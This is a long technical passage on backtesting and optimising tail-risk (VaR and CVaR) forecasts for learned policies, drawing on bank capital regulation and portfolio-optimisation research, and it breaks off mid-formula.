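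For a frozen policy with a single CVaR forecast, the tester doesn't need a VaR forecast. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* uses separate calibration episodes to find a lower bound that the true VaR is very unlikely to fall below. With 1,000 calibration episodes at α = 1% and an error probability of 0.1%, this bound is the 22nd highest cost. The method then computes M for every possible VaR between the bound and K, and uses the smallest M. It uses this range rather than a single VaR estimate because any error in the estimate would also raise the average score. A small correction covers the chance that the bound is wrong. The test requires independent episodes, which a simulator can supply, and using the smallest M makes it slower to reject bad forecasts.

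### How many episodes the test needs

In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) used simulations to estimate how many independent outcomes the test needs to detect a CVaR forecast that is too low. They ran each setting 1,000 times with up to 6,000 outcomes. The table shows the number needed for 80% power.

| α | True costs | Forecast | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
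| 5% | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Normal model: CVaR 2.66, truth 2.89 | 3,058 | 5,407 |
| 1% | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | Normal model: CVaR 3.44, truth 4.45 | 1,218 | 2,114 |
| 1% | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | VaR and CVaR at 80% of the truth | 1,371 | 2,343 |
| 1% | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | VaR correct, CVaR at 88% of the truth | 4,406 | over 6,000 |
| 1% | GPD tail, ξ = 0.2 | VaR and CVaR at 70% of the truth | 2,409 | 4,080 |
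| 0.1% | GPD tail, ξ = 0.2 | VaR and CVaR at 70% of the truth | over 6,000 | over 6,000 |
| 0.1% | GPD tail, ξ = −0.2 | VaR and CVaR at 70% of the truth | 1,983 | 3,388 |

The normal model has the same mean and variance as the true distribution. It is easier to reject at α = 1% than at 5%, even though there are fewer exceedances at 1%, because its CVaR is 23% too low at 1% but only 8% too low at 5%.

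The heavy GPD tail comes from the worked example on extrapolation, where the true CVaR at α = 0.1% was 8.7. A forecast at 70% of the true values gives a VaR of 4.15 and a CVaR of 6.1. About 0.24% of episodes exceed that VaR, instead of the intended 0.1%, so 6,000 episodes contain about 15 exceedances rather than the six expected under the forecast. A backtest often fails to detect even an error this large.

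A percentage error alone doesn't determine the sample size. The Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom has ξ = 0.2, like the GPD tail. But when the VaR and CVaR forecasts are both 80% of the true values, α = 1% and the threshold is 3.5, the test needs 1,371 outcomes for the Student-t costs and more than 6,000 for the GPD costs. The sample sizes differ because the same percentage error is a larger share of the true gap between VaR and CVaR for the Student-t costs. Their CVaR forecast is too low by 0.89, or 82% of the gap, while the GPD forecast is too low by 0.72, or 42% of the gap. If a policy usually costs nothing and occasionally costs a lot, the gap is a large part of CVaR, so the test will probably need a sample size closer to the GPD one.

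Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend a threshold of 3.5 for a false-alarm rate of about 5%, but that threshold only guarantees a rate of at most 1/3.5, or 29%. When they tested correct forecasts at α = 1% on up to 1,000 outcomes, M reached 3.5 in 3.7% of runs with normal losses and 3.1% with Student-t losses. A longer run gives M more chances to cross the threshold, so those rates may not hold for a test of 5,000 episodes. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 5% requires a threshold of 20, which takes about 70% more outcomes to reach in the table entries where both numbers are known.

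For cases outside the table, Oestmann and Dickhaus derive a formula. It assumes that the VaR forecast is correct, that the forecast gap K − V is a fraction r of the true gap, and that every exceedance overshoots by the same amount. The best betting fraction is then

λ = α(1 − r) / (1 − αr)

With this λ, each exceedance multiplies M by 1/r and every other episode multiplies it by 1 − λ. At α = 1% and r = 0.5, an exceedance doubles M and any other episode reduces it by 0.5%. After 1,811 episodes, M is above 3.5 if at least 15 were exceedances. The expected number is 18, and the chance of at least 15 is 80%.

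The required number of episodes is proportional to 1/α and to 1/(1 − r)². At α = 0.1%, the same error takes 18,124 episodes to detect. Costs that vary in the tail usually need more episodes than the formula gives. For the Student-t costs at α = 1%, r = 0.5 corresponds to the row with CVaR at 88% of the truth. The simulations in that row needed 4,406 outcomes, 2.4 times the formula's figure. Extrapolating with this ratio, as Oestmann and Dickhaus suggest, gives about 44,000 episodes at α = 0.1%. A test can also need fewer episodes than the formula gives, because the formula counts only tests where M is above the threshold at the end. With early stopping, the formula's idealised costs needed only 1,137 episodes at α = 1%.

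### Forecasts that differ by starting state

A critic may forecast a different VaR and CVaR for each starting state. The e-backtest allows this because it scores each episode using that episode's forecasts, then combines the scores in one product. Dividing by the expected overshoot puts safe and dangerous layouts on the same scale. The costs don't need to be independent or identically distributed, as long as each forecast is made before its outcome.

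If a critic predicts a VaR and a CVaR of zero and the episode has any cost, the score is infinite, and the test rejects the forecast immediately if λ is positive. The rejection is correct, because a CVaR of zero means that costs are impossible. But a critic that has seen few failures may predict zero for many states. A developer who doesn't mean those zeros literally should set a minimum CVaR before the test and use the same minimum in the deployed system.

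The safety claim usually concerns the CVaR of all episodes together, which can be much higher than the average of the CVaR forecasts for individual states. To get a pooled forecast from a distributional critic, the tester draws many starting states from the deployment population, samples a cost for each from the critic's predicted distribution, and computes VaR and CVaR from the combined sample. The tester then uses these two values as the forecast for every episode.

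A pooled forecast can pass a backtest even if the critic is badly wrong about individual states. Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated a related case, in which the true risk rose and fell over time but the forecasts stayed constant at roughly the right average level. At α = 1% and a threshold of 3.5, the test needed 1,841 outcomes to reach 80% power when the random shocks were normal, and more than 6,000 when they followed a Student-t distribution. If starting states are drawn independently, the backtest won't reject a correct pooled forecast even with unlimited data, because the forecast describes outcomes across all starting states, not for each one.

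To check the individual forecasts more closely, the tester can sort starting states into groups before the test and keep a separate running product for each group. The average of these products has the same false-alarm guarantee as a single product, but the test has less power. With ten groups, if only one has bad forecasts and the other products are near zero, its product has to reach 200 before the average reaches 20.

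Risk can also change over the course of a deployment log, and many good episodes can then obscure the evidence from a bad period. Computing λ from only recent outcomes helps. Oestmann and Dickhaus tested constant forecasts on losses whose spread rose and fell every 500 outcomes. M reached 3.5 within 1,000 outcomes in 65% of runs when λ was computed from the last 50 outcomes, and in 36% when it was computed from all previous outcomes.

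### What a pass means

A forecast passes if M has not reached the threshold by the end of the planned run. A pass is stronger evidence that the forecast is correct when the test has more power. Suppose half the critics tested understate CVaR by the smallest error worth detecting, the other half are correct, and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

| Power of the test | Share of passing critics that understate CVaR |
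|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

If a backtest has 30% power, a pass lowers the chance that the critic is wrong only from 50% to 42%. Anyone reporting a backtest should therefore state the size of error it could detect, its power to detect that error, and the tail assumed in computing the power. For example, they could report that the forecast passed a test with an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true CVaR were 25 and the costs had a GPD tail with ξ = 0.2.

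The assumed tail matters because, as Oestmann and Dickhaus prove, for any number of outcomes and any factor by which the forecast is too low, there is a cost distribution under which the forecast will probably pass the backtest. Suppose a CVaR forecast of 20 at α = 1% is correct except that it omits a failure that costs a million and happens once in 100,000 episodes. That failure raises the true CVaR by about 1,000, but a backtest of 6,000 episodes has a 94% chance of missing it. A known maximum cost limits how much a missed failure can raise the CVaR, as in the calculations based on the rule of three.

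A low final M can result from a forecast that was far too high, an error this test can't detect, so it isn't evidence that the forecast is accurate. If a safety case needs evidence that CVaR is below the limit, the tester has to compute an upper confidence bound on CVaR, which usually takes many more episodes than a backtest.

### After a failed test

A rejection means the VaR forecast, the CVaR forecast or both were wrong. Counting exceedances and estimating CVaR directly from the same episodes can help show which. The developer may also train on those episodes, but can't then use them to test the new version.

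The guarantee requires each forecast to be fixed before its outcome is observed, so it doesn't hold when a critic is retrained on outcomes and then tested on them again. Suppose a critic's forecast fails a test on 1,000 layouts because of 12 high-cost episodes. The developer adds those episodes to the training data, and the critic learns to predict high costs for those 12 layouts. When the test is repeated on the same 1,000 layouts, the large scores disappear and the forecast passes, even if the critic is no better on new layouts. If the policy has also changed, the old episodes don't show what the new policy would do.

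If a developer keeps testing new versions on the same episodes until one passes, the choice of version depends on the outcomes, even if the episodes were held back from training. Each new version therefore needs new episodes and a running product that starts again at 1. But if a test has not rejected the forecast and the policy and critic stay the same, the tester can add new episodes to the existing product without losing the false-alarm guarantee.

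Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad version will pass, even with new episodes each time. If a test has 80% power, a bad version passes 20% of the time, and the chance that at least one of five bad versions passes is 67%. To keep that chance below 20%, each test needs about 96% power, and therefore more episodes. The developer should decide in advance how many attempts to allow, and report the failed ones along with the pass.

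## What banks found when they backtested tail forecasts

Banks have backtested tail forecasts every quarter since the late 1990s, and the results affect how much capital they need, which is the shareholder funding that absorbs losses. In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed rules that let a bank calculate the capital for its trading from its own VaR forecasts. Capital is expensive, so a bank saves money if its forecast is too low. Supervisors use the backtest to reduce this incentive to underestimate risk.

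### The multiplier of three

The 1996 requirement was the larger of two numbers:

capital = max(latest VaR, m × average VaR over the past 60 days)

The VaR covered ten trading days at α = 1%, and the multiplier m was at least 3. The Committee chose 3 to allow for errors in the models. Gerhard Stahl, a German bank supervisor, justified the choice mathematically a year later in *Three Cheers* (1997).

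Stahl used Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with a finite variance, an outcome lies k or more standard deviations from the mean with probability at most 1/k². If the distribution is symmetric around zero, at most half of that probability is on the loss side:

P(loss ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/(2k²)

Setting the right-hand side to 1% gives k = √50 ≈ 7.07. A normal model puts VaR at 2.33 standard deviations, and 7.07/2.33 ≈ 3.03, so three times the normal model's VaR is about enough to cover the 1% tail threshold of any symmetric distribution with the same standard deviation.

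The same calculation gives a multiplier of 1.9 at α = 5% and 7.2 at α = 0.1%, so a developer cannot reuse the multiplier of 3 for another tail fraction. The calculation also assumes symmetry, which episode costs rarely have, and without that assumption the multiplier at α = 1% rises to 4.3. The argument allows for a model with the wrong tail shape, but it treats the standard deviation as known. If the true standard deviation is twice the model's, the multiplier has to double.

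### Exceedance counts and their consequences

Each quarter, a bank counts the days among the last 250 on which its loss exceeded its one-day VaR at α = 1%. Banks call these days exceptions, and a correct forecast produces 2.5 of them on average. The table compares the original multipliers, which still appear in the Basel Committee's *MAR99 Application guidance*, with the current ones from its *MAR32 Internal models approach*.

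| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Original multiplier | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The increases are meant to bring a weak model back to the 1% standard. Five exceedances in 250 days is a rate of 2%. For normal losses, VaR at 1% is about 1.14 times VaR at 2%, and 3 × 1.14 is roughly 3.4.

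The Committee uses three zones because no single cut-off works with 250 days. These probabilities come from the Basel Committee's *MAR99 Guidance on use of the internal models approach*:

| True exceedance rate | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct forecast) | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 56% | 3% |
| 3% | 87% | 22% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 81% |

A cut-off of five exceedances penalises one correct model in nine and still misses 44% of models with twice the intended exceedance rate. Raising the cut-off to ten almost never penalises a correct model, but misses 78% of models with three times the intended rate. The supervisor therefore presumes that the increase applies in the amber zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, and the supervisor can also withdraw permission to use the model.

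That last power matters because the multiplier never rises by more than a third. A bank that reports half its true VaR will almost certainly end up in the red zone, but under the original rules it would then hold four times the reported figure, which is only two thirds of what it would hold if it reported accurately and stayed in the green zone.

If a bank cannot compute its VaR or its profit for a day, that day counts as an exceedance, so a broken system can't improve the bank's record. The same rule would suit backtests of learned policies, where an episode that crashes the simulator would count as an exceedance.

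Banks must also document and explain every exceedance. The original guidance divides the causes into basic faults such as misreported positions, a model that is too coarse, bad luck or an unexpected market move, and trades made after the forecast. For a learned policy, the corresponding causes would be a bug in the cost function, a critic that lacks a relevant input, chance or a changed environment, and a policy update after the forecast, so a better critic would address only some of them.

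### Too few exceedances, then too many

*How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) was the first detailed study of banks' own forecasts. It compared daily VaR with trading results at six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. The forecasts were generally conservative, with fewer exceedances than expected at most banks. But losses sometimes exceeded VaR by a wide margin, and the exceedances tended to cluster. The models were slow to adjust when markets became more volatile.

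Berkowitz and O'Brien also fitted a simple time-series model to each bank's past profits and losses, without information about the bank's holdings. It tracked changes in volatility better than the bank's own model and gave comparable protection with a lower average VaR. A cost critic should have to pass the same comparison against a forecast based only on recent episode costs.

Canadian banks were even more cautious. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found that losses exceeded the banks' forecasts twice in 7,354 trading days, when correct forecasts would have been exceeded about 74 times. Part of such a gap can arise because trading results often include fees, a steady income that offsets losses. The Basel Committee's original guidance warns that including fees can hide problems with a model.

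Banks with long records of almost no exceedances had many during the financial crisis. UBS reported 29 in 2007 alone. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2014) found the same reversal at large US banks, whose forecasts were highly conservative before the crisis but whose exceedances during it were excessive and clustered.

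Many banks estimated VaR from one or more years of past price changes, so their estimates rose slowly when markets became turbulent. If losses are normally distributed and volatility doubles while VaR stays the same, the share of trading days on which losses exceed VaR rises from 1% to 12%, or about 30 days a year. If volatility triples, the share is 22%, or almost five days a month.

Markets moved sharply in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and many banks had a burst of exceedances. Under the normal rules, their multipliers would have risen during the crisis and stayed high until those days dropped out of the 250-day window. Regulators softened the effect. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase against another capital charge. The European Central Bank lowered the part of the multiplier that it sets, and an EU law passed in June 2020 allowed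 supervisors to disregard exceedances from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from faults in the model.

According to the original guidance, a sudden change in markets can cause many exceedances for one reason, but supervisors should make allowances only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". There was a good argument for relief in 2020, because higher requirements could have pushed banks to sell into a falling market, but the forecasts had still been too low. Similarly, if a developer sets aside a cluster of bad episodes because conditions had changed, the critic may not need redesigning, but its forecasts were still wrong for the conditions in which the policy was operating.

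### Capital from CVaR, backtests of VaR

After the financial crisis, the Committee decided to replace VaR with CVaR. It adopted the change in 2016 as part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). It also raised the tail fraction from 1% to 2.5%, which banks call the 97.5% level. For normally distributed losses, this hardly changes the risk estimate, since CVaR at 2.5% is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 1% is 2.33. For heavier tails, CVaR is higher.

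The Basel Committee's *MAR33 Internal models approach* also requires the forecast to reflect a crisis. A bank finds the 12 months since at least 2007 in which its current portfolio would have done worst. Because old prices don't exist for everything it now holds, it calculates CVaR for that period from a reduced set of risk factors, such as interest rates and share prices with long histories. It then scales the result up:

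CVaR = stressed CVaR (reduced set) × current CVaR (full set) / current CVaR (reduced set)

The ratio cannot go below 1. If the three figures are 60, 12 and 10, the result is 60 × 12/10 = 72. The calculation starts from ten-day losses and extends to as many as 120 days for assets that are hard to sell. The bank also has to repeat the calculation for each class of risk and add up the results. This sum gets half the weight in the requirement, which limits how far the bank can rely on its own estimate that different losses won't occur together.

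The backtest, however, still uses one-day VaR, estimated from recent data. It uses VaR partly because counting exceedances requires few assumptions, whereas the CVaR tests described earlier need further forecasts or more data, and 250 days include only about six from the worst 2.5%. The horizon is one day partly because the portfolio changes too much over ten days for a comparison with a ten-day forecast to mean much.

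The stressed CVaR is harder to backtest because it describes what the portfolio would lose in a year like 2008, and an ordinary year provides no outcomes to compare it with. The backtest checks the model that produces the figure, but only over one day and under current conditions, so it does not check the figure that determines capital. A developer who trains against a critic's CVaR but tests only its VaR would have the same gap but could close it, because a simulator can produce the missing outcomes.

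Banks also backtest each trading desk, a team that trades one group of products. A desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceedances at α = 1% or more than 30 at α = 2.5% in a year. These limits are so loose that a desk whose losses exceed its 1% VaR on 5% of days would stay within the 12-exceedance limit 52% of the time, according to the Committee's probabilities.

Banks must estimate losses from defaults by bond issuers and other borrowers at α = 0.1% over a full year, a loss expected once in a thousand years. *MAR33* states that robust validation by standard backtesting "will not be possible" at that level. The Committee tells banks to rely instead on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios, including events that have never happened. Tail estimates for a learned policy with α = 0.1% are easier to validate only if its episodes are short and its simulator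 is realistic.

### Checks on the model's inputs

Because exceedances are so scarce, the rules include two checks that use other data. The profit-and-loss attribution test asks whether the risk model contains what actually moves the desk's profits. For each of the last 250 days, the bank takes the positions held at the end of the previous day and calculates their profit or loss twice, once with the risk model and once with the full pricing systems that the traders use. It then compares the two series:

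| Result | Spearman correlation (agreement in rank order) | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance (largest gap between the distributions) |
|---|---|---|
| Green: model allowed | above 0.80 | below 0.09 |
| Amber: model allowed, with extra capital | between green and red on at least one measure, red on neither | between green and red on at least one measure, red on neither |
| Red: model not allowed | below 0.70 | above 0.12 |

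For a learned policy, the equivalent would be to take the actions from real episodes, replay them in the simulator, and compare the simulated costs with the real ones. Even episodes without a failure then provide information.

But the test is a weak check on the tail. If a risk model reproduces 244 days perfectly and treats the six worst days as average ones, the correlation is still 0.96 and the distance is 0.024, so the desk gets a green result. All six days could be exceedances and the desk would still be well within its limit of 12. A simulator could pass the same two checks while leaving out the cause of the worst failures.

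Under the second check, a bank may include a risk factor in its CVaR model only if it has enough real prices for that factor, from actual trades or firm quotes. The Basel standard requires 100 in a year, or 24 if no 90-day period contains fewer than four. Neither number is large enough to estimate a tail. On average, 24 price changes would include fewer than one from the worst 2.5%. The check shows only that a market exists and that the bank isn't relying on invented prices.

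If a risk factor fails, the bank must hold capital for a stress scenario at least as severe as the CVaR standard. If it can't produce a scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss. The rule of three bounds unseen failures in the same way.

### Standardised requirements and floors

A desk that is not allowed to use a model must use the standardised approach, a set of formulas with risk weights fixed by regulators. The same formulas limit how far a bank's models can lower its capital requirement. Under the Basel standard, a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine that requirement, cannot fall below 72.5% of the total the formulas give. If the models give 50 and the formulas give 100, the bank must use 72.5.

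A floor protects against an error that a multiplier can't correct. If a model misses a risk altogether and forecasts a loss of zero, three times the forecast is still zero. The floor doesn't depend on the forecast, but its formulas have to be adequate. It also applies to the bank as a whole, so it may not catch a very low figure for a single desk.

### The rules in December 2026

The United States has not yet put the FRTB into effect. Its three federal bank regulators withdrew a 2023 proposal and published a new one on March 19, 2026. The new proposal would make the standardised approach the default. The OCC (2026), one of the three regulators, calls that approach a "credible fallback approach". Banks would need approval for each desk where they want to use a model.

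Several proposed changes would make models easier to use. The proposal lowers the minimum number of price observations from 100 to 24. According to Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), it also removes the correlation measure from the attribution test and, in some circumstances, caps model-based capital requirements at the standardised amount. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) adds that a poor attribution result would have no automatic consequences for the first three years. But a desk that failed its backtest would have to switch to the standardised approach immediately.

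Dropping the correlation measure weakens the check because the remaining distance measure compares only the two distributions. A risk model could assign large losses to the wrong days and still pass. The backtest would catch some of these models, but only through exceedances.

The proposal has no effective date. Comments closed on June 18, and in a later summary, *US Basel III Endgame* (2026), the derivatives trade association ISDA was still pressing for changes before a final rule. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk teams will struggle to get the resources to prepare without a deadline.

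Banks have a financial incentive to use models. In a joint letter, the trade associations ISDA, SIFMA and IIF (2026) estimated that risk-weighted assets for market risk at the eight largest US banking groups in the global system would rise by 89% if every desk used the standardised approach, and by 30% if the desks that have approval today used models. The associations want lower requirements, and the regulators estimate an increase of about 21% for a slightly larger group of banks. Even with models, about half of the market-risk capital in the industry estimate comes from default risk, for which the US proposal allows only standardised formulas.

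Despite this incentive, few desks elsewhere use models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, chose the standardised approach but hope their regulators will follow the softer US version. The EU has postponed its start date to January 2027. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the temporary relief the EU granted in June 2026 had done little to encourage the use of models. Britain plans to introduce most of the rules in January 2027 and the part on internal models a year later.

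*FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect that a reform inspired by the US proposal will increase the use of models only slightly, on a limited number of desks. In remarks carried by Mondo Visione, ISDA has blamed the complexity of the tests for the limited use of models and argued that the tests could end the use of internal models altogether. This could happen even if the models are good, because a bank will use the formula if proving that a model is good costs more than the capital it saves.

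### What carries over to learned policies

Of the problems banks faced, the shortage of data carries over least to reinforcement learning. In 10,000 simulated episodes at α = 1%, a correct forecast would produce about 100 exceedances and a forecast with twice the intended exceedance rate would produce about 200, so counting exceedances would almost always distinguish the two. The loose limits and wide amber zone that banks need with 250 days of data would be hard to justify for a policy that can run in a simulator.

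The problem of changing conditions applies fully to reinforcement learning, but tests in a simulator don't reveal it. The simulator's episodes all come from the same distribution, so passing there is about as much evidence for a forecast as banks had for theirs before 2007. Only outcomes from real operation can reveal a shift, and a robot that completes one long task a day collects them no faster than a bank does.

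The policy also changes during training, just as a bank's portfolio changes every day. The bank's 250 outcomes come from 250 different portfolios, each with its own forecast, so the backtest evaluates the forecasting method rather than any one forecast. A developer could do the same by recording a forecast for each version of the policy, running a new episode with that version, and counting exceedances across all versions.

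A good pooled record would still be weak evidence about the version that the developer deploys. Suppose a critic forecasts VaR at α = 1% correctly for 990 of 1,000 versions, but its forecasts for the other ten are so low that half of all episodes exceed them. With one new episode per version, the expected number of exceedances is 9.9 + 5, or about 15. Kupiec's test accepts up to 16, so the critic would probably pass. If training favors versions with low forecast risk, the deployed policy could easily be one of those ten.

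## What optimisation does to an estimated tail

When a developer picks the policy with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate tends to be too low. This selection bias occurs even if every estimate is correct on average.

### The safest-looking of 100 policies

Suppose the limit on CVaR is 25, and 100 policies all have a true CVaR of 30. A developer estimates each policy's CVaR from its own episodes, with independent, roughly normal errors and a standard error of 3, or 10%. The lowest of 100 such errors is on average 2.5 standard errors below zero. The policy that looks safest therefore has an estimated CVaR of about 22.5 on average, which is 25% too low and within the limit.

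| Policies compared | Average error of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one estimate is below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 10 | −15% | 39% |
| 100 | −25% | 99% |
| 1,000 | −32% | nearly 100% |

In practice, candidate policies differ in risk, which reduces the bias. If the true CVaRs vary around 30 with a standard deviation of 3, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 19.4, and the true CVaR of the policy selected averages 24.7. That policy is safer than the average candidate, but only half of the apparent improvement is real.

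With heavy tails, the errors are not normal. In Danielsson and Zhou's simulations with 1,000 observations and ξ = 0.4, the standard error of CVaR was 31%. If the errors were normal, the lowest of 100 estimates would be 78% too low. The true figure is closer to 40%, because the large errors are mostly overestimates.

A training run considers far more than 100 policies, but the errors in their risk estimates are correlated, because similar policies tend to fail in the same situations and often share a critic. An error that all candidates share doesn't affect which one looks safest. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, only a tenth of their variance affects the choice, and the bias shrinks by a factor of about three. A million such candidates produce a bias of 15%, the same as ten independent ones. The shared error can still make every estimate too low.

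Gradient-based training also finds errors more efficiently than random sampling. Suppose small changes to a policy don't affect its true risk, but the estimate has an independent random slope error for each of p parameters. The step that lowers the estimate most changes it √p times as much as a typical random step of the same length, because it exploits all the errors at once. For 10,000 parameters, the factor is 100. In a real network the errors overlap, so the factor is smaller.

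The harm also depends on how long an error lasts. If every update uses fresh episodes, each batch has different errors. A replay buffer or a fixed set of training layouts can preserve the same error for thousands of updates, and the policy can keep moving towards it.

### Portfolios chosen for low CVaR

Investment portfolios allow a direct test, because researchers can simulate a market in which they know the true CVaR. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, simulated monthly returns for five stock indices, using a normal distribution fitted to real data. They chose the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR at α = 1% and compared the estimate with the true CVaR. The table shows the ranges over 50 simulated histories, as losses per month.

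| Months of data | Estimated CVaR | True CVaR | True CVaR if the investor minimises variance instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7% to 3.8% | 4.7% to 7.2% | 4.7% to 5.6% |
| 200 | 3.1% to 4.9% | 4.7% to 6.6% | 4.6% to 4.8% |
| 400 | 3.8% to 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.6% | 4.6% to 4.7% |

With 50 months of data, even the highest CVaR estimate for the optimised portfolios was below the lowest true value. Selection explains only part of this gap. At α = 1%, the CVaR estimate from 50 months is the loss in the worst month, which is usually too low for any portfolio. Lim and colleagues therefore also drew portfolios at random. The estimates for these random portfolios were slightly too low, while those for the optimised portfolios were generally much further below the true values.

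Minimising variance worked better here because it uses every month of data and, for normal returns, gives nearly the same portfolio as minimising CVaR. In a market with occasional power-law crashes, the advantage depended on the amount of data. With 400 months, portfolios chosen for low CVaR had a true CVaR of 9.9% to 11.8%, while portfolios chosen for low variance had one of 9.8% to 15.8%.

In a third market, crashes with exponentially distributed losses occurred in 5% of months, so about 8% of 50-month histories contain no crash. The lowest CVaR estimate was 1.9%, but every optimised portfolio in that market had a true CVaR of at least 21.9%.

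### When the optimisation has no finite solution

With more assets, the investor has more ways to fit the noise. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) calculates how much data the optimisation needs when all assets have independent normal returns with the same risk. The best portfolio then holds equal amounts of each. The table uses α = 2.5% and sets that portfolio's CVaR to 1. The estimated values come from solving the paper's equations.

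| Observations per asset | Observations for 100 assets | Estimated CVaR of the chosen portfolio | Its true CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 7,200 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 35 | 3,500 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 0.74 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.53 | 1.46 |
| about 2 | about 200 | 0 | unlimited |

As data become scarcer, the optimised portfolio's estimated tail risk looks better while the portfolio itself gets worse. With fewer than about two observations per asset, the optimisation problem has no finite solution.

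This happens because the model lets investors sell assets short, which means holding negative amounts. In a small sample, one combination of assets may happen to beat another in every period. Buying more of the first and shorting more of the second then lowers the estimated CVaR without limit. Caccioli and colleagues call this a mirage of arbitrage, because the pattern can vanish in the next sample. Variance can't fall below zero, so minimising it breaks down only when observations don't outnumber assets. *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) shows that minimising CVaR has no solution for some samples even when observations do outnumber assets.

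An investor who knows that returns are normal and estimates only their means and covariances needs about 680 observations, instead of 3,500, to find a portfolio within 10% of the best. In simulations, heavy-tailed returns with ξ = 1/3 took almost four times as much data as normal returns to get within 5%.

### How far the analogy with neural policies goes

A policy trained on a fixed buffer or a fixed set of layouts resembles these portfolios, because the algorithm adjusts many parameters using few tail observations and evaluates the result on the same data. With 3,500 observations at α = 2.5%, the investor has about 88 tail observations for 100 assets. A neural network usually has far fewer tail observations per parameter.

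The lack of a finite solution doesn't carry over to policies whose costs can't be negative, because their estimated CVaR can't fall below zero. Caccioli and colleagues note that banning short selling also removes this instability, although the portfolio's composition may still vary widely between samples. Training such a policy will therefore always produce an answer, so a developer may see a reassuringly low estimate in cases where an investor's optimisation would visibly fail.

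The figure of 35 observations per asset does not translate into 35 episodes per parameter, because a portfolio's return is a weighted sum of asset returns, while many network parameters have overlapping effects. Training methods also often limit how far each update can move the policy.

The investor's choices also don't affect the market in these models, so every portfolio can be evaluated on the same returns. But a policy's actions change what happens next, so evaluating each new policy requires either new episodes, which bring new errors, or predictions from a critic.

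### Moving harm beyond the quantile

Optimisation can also exploit the fact that VaR doesn't measure how large the worst costs are. Suppose the VaR limit is 25 at α = 1%, and a cautious policy costs 30 in 2% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Its VaR is 30, so it breaks the limit. A faster policy that costs 1,000 in 0.9% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a VaR of zero and meets the limit, although its average cost is 15 times as high.

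In 2001, Basak and Shapiro showed that an investor with a VaR limit can do best by insuring against moderate losses, which is enough to meet the limit, and leaving the worst outcomes uninsured because protection against them is expensive. Losses in those outcomes can then be larger than without the limit. Maximising reward under a similar constraint favours the same strategy if preventing a policy's worst failures would greatly reduce its reward.

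Banks can also report a lower VaR without changing what they hold. Danielsson and Zhou ask how low a VaR a bank can report and still expect to stay in the green zone, which allows up to four exceedances in 250 days. They calculate that, with ξ = 1/3, a bank can report a VaR 6% below the true value and have the same 89% chance of a green result as with a correct forecast. With four years of data, the possible understatement falls to 2%.

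These figures result from a normal approximation. With exact binomial probabilities, a bank that wants an 89% chance of passing the test cannot lower its VaR, because losses would then exceed it more often. But if the bank accepts an 80% chance of passing, it can report a VaR that losses exceed on 1.24% of days. That VaR is too low by 4% when ξ = 0.2, 7% when ξ = 1/3 and 10% when ξ = 1/2. The exact results therefore still support Danielsson and Zhou's main concern that the heavier the tail, the more a bank can understate its risk for the same chance of detection. They also warn that a bank can choose whichever estimation method gives the best results over the test period, which is selection bias among methods instead of policies.

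### Whether CVaR closes the loophole

Danielsson and Zhou consider CVaR harder to manipulate than VaR, but an estimate of CVaR counts harm beyond the quantile only if that harm appears in the sample. Every policy in this table has a true CVaR of 50 at α = 1%, twice the limit of 25. The last two columns give the chance that the plain estimate meets the limit.

| Failure rate | Cost of a failure | 1,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
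|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 100 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 61% | under 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 90% | 7% |

With 1,000 episodes, an algorithm that selects for low estimated CVaR will favor policies with rare, severe failures over equally risky policies with common, mild ones. The loophole therefore remains, but it now covers failures too rare for the sample instead of failures rarer than α, and it shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

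### Why CVaR training ignores success

Optimising CVaR is also inefficient. The standard policy gradient for CVaR runs N episodes and uses only the worst αN:

gradient = (1/(αN)) × Σ (Cᵢ − VaR) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

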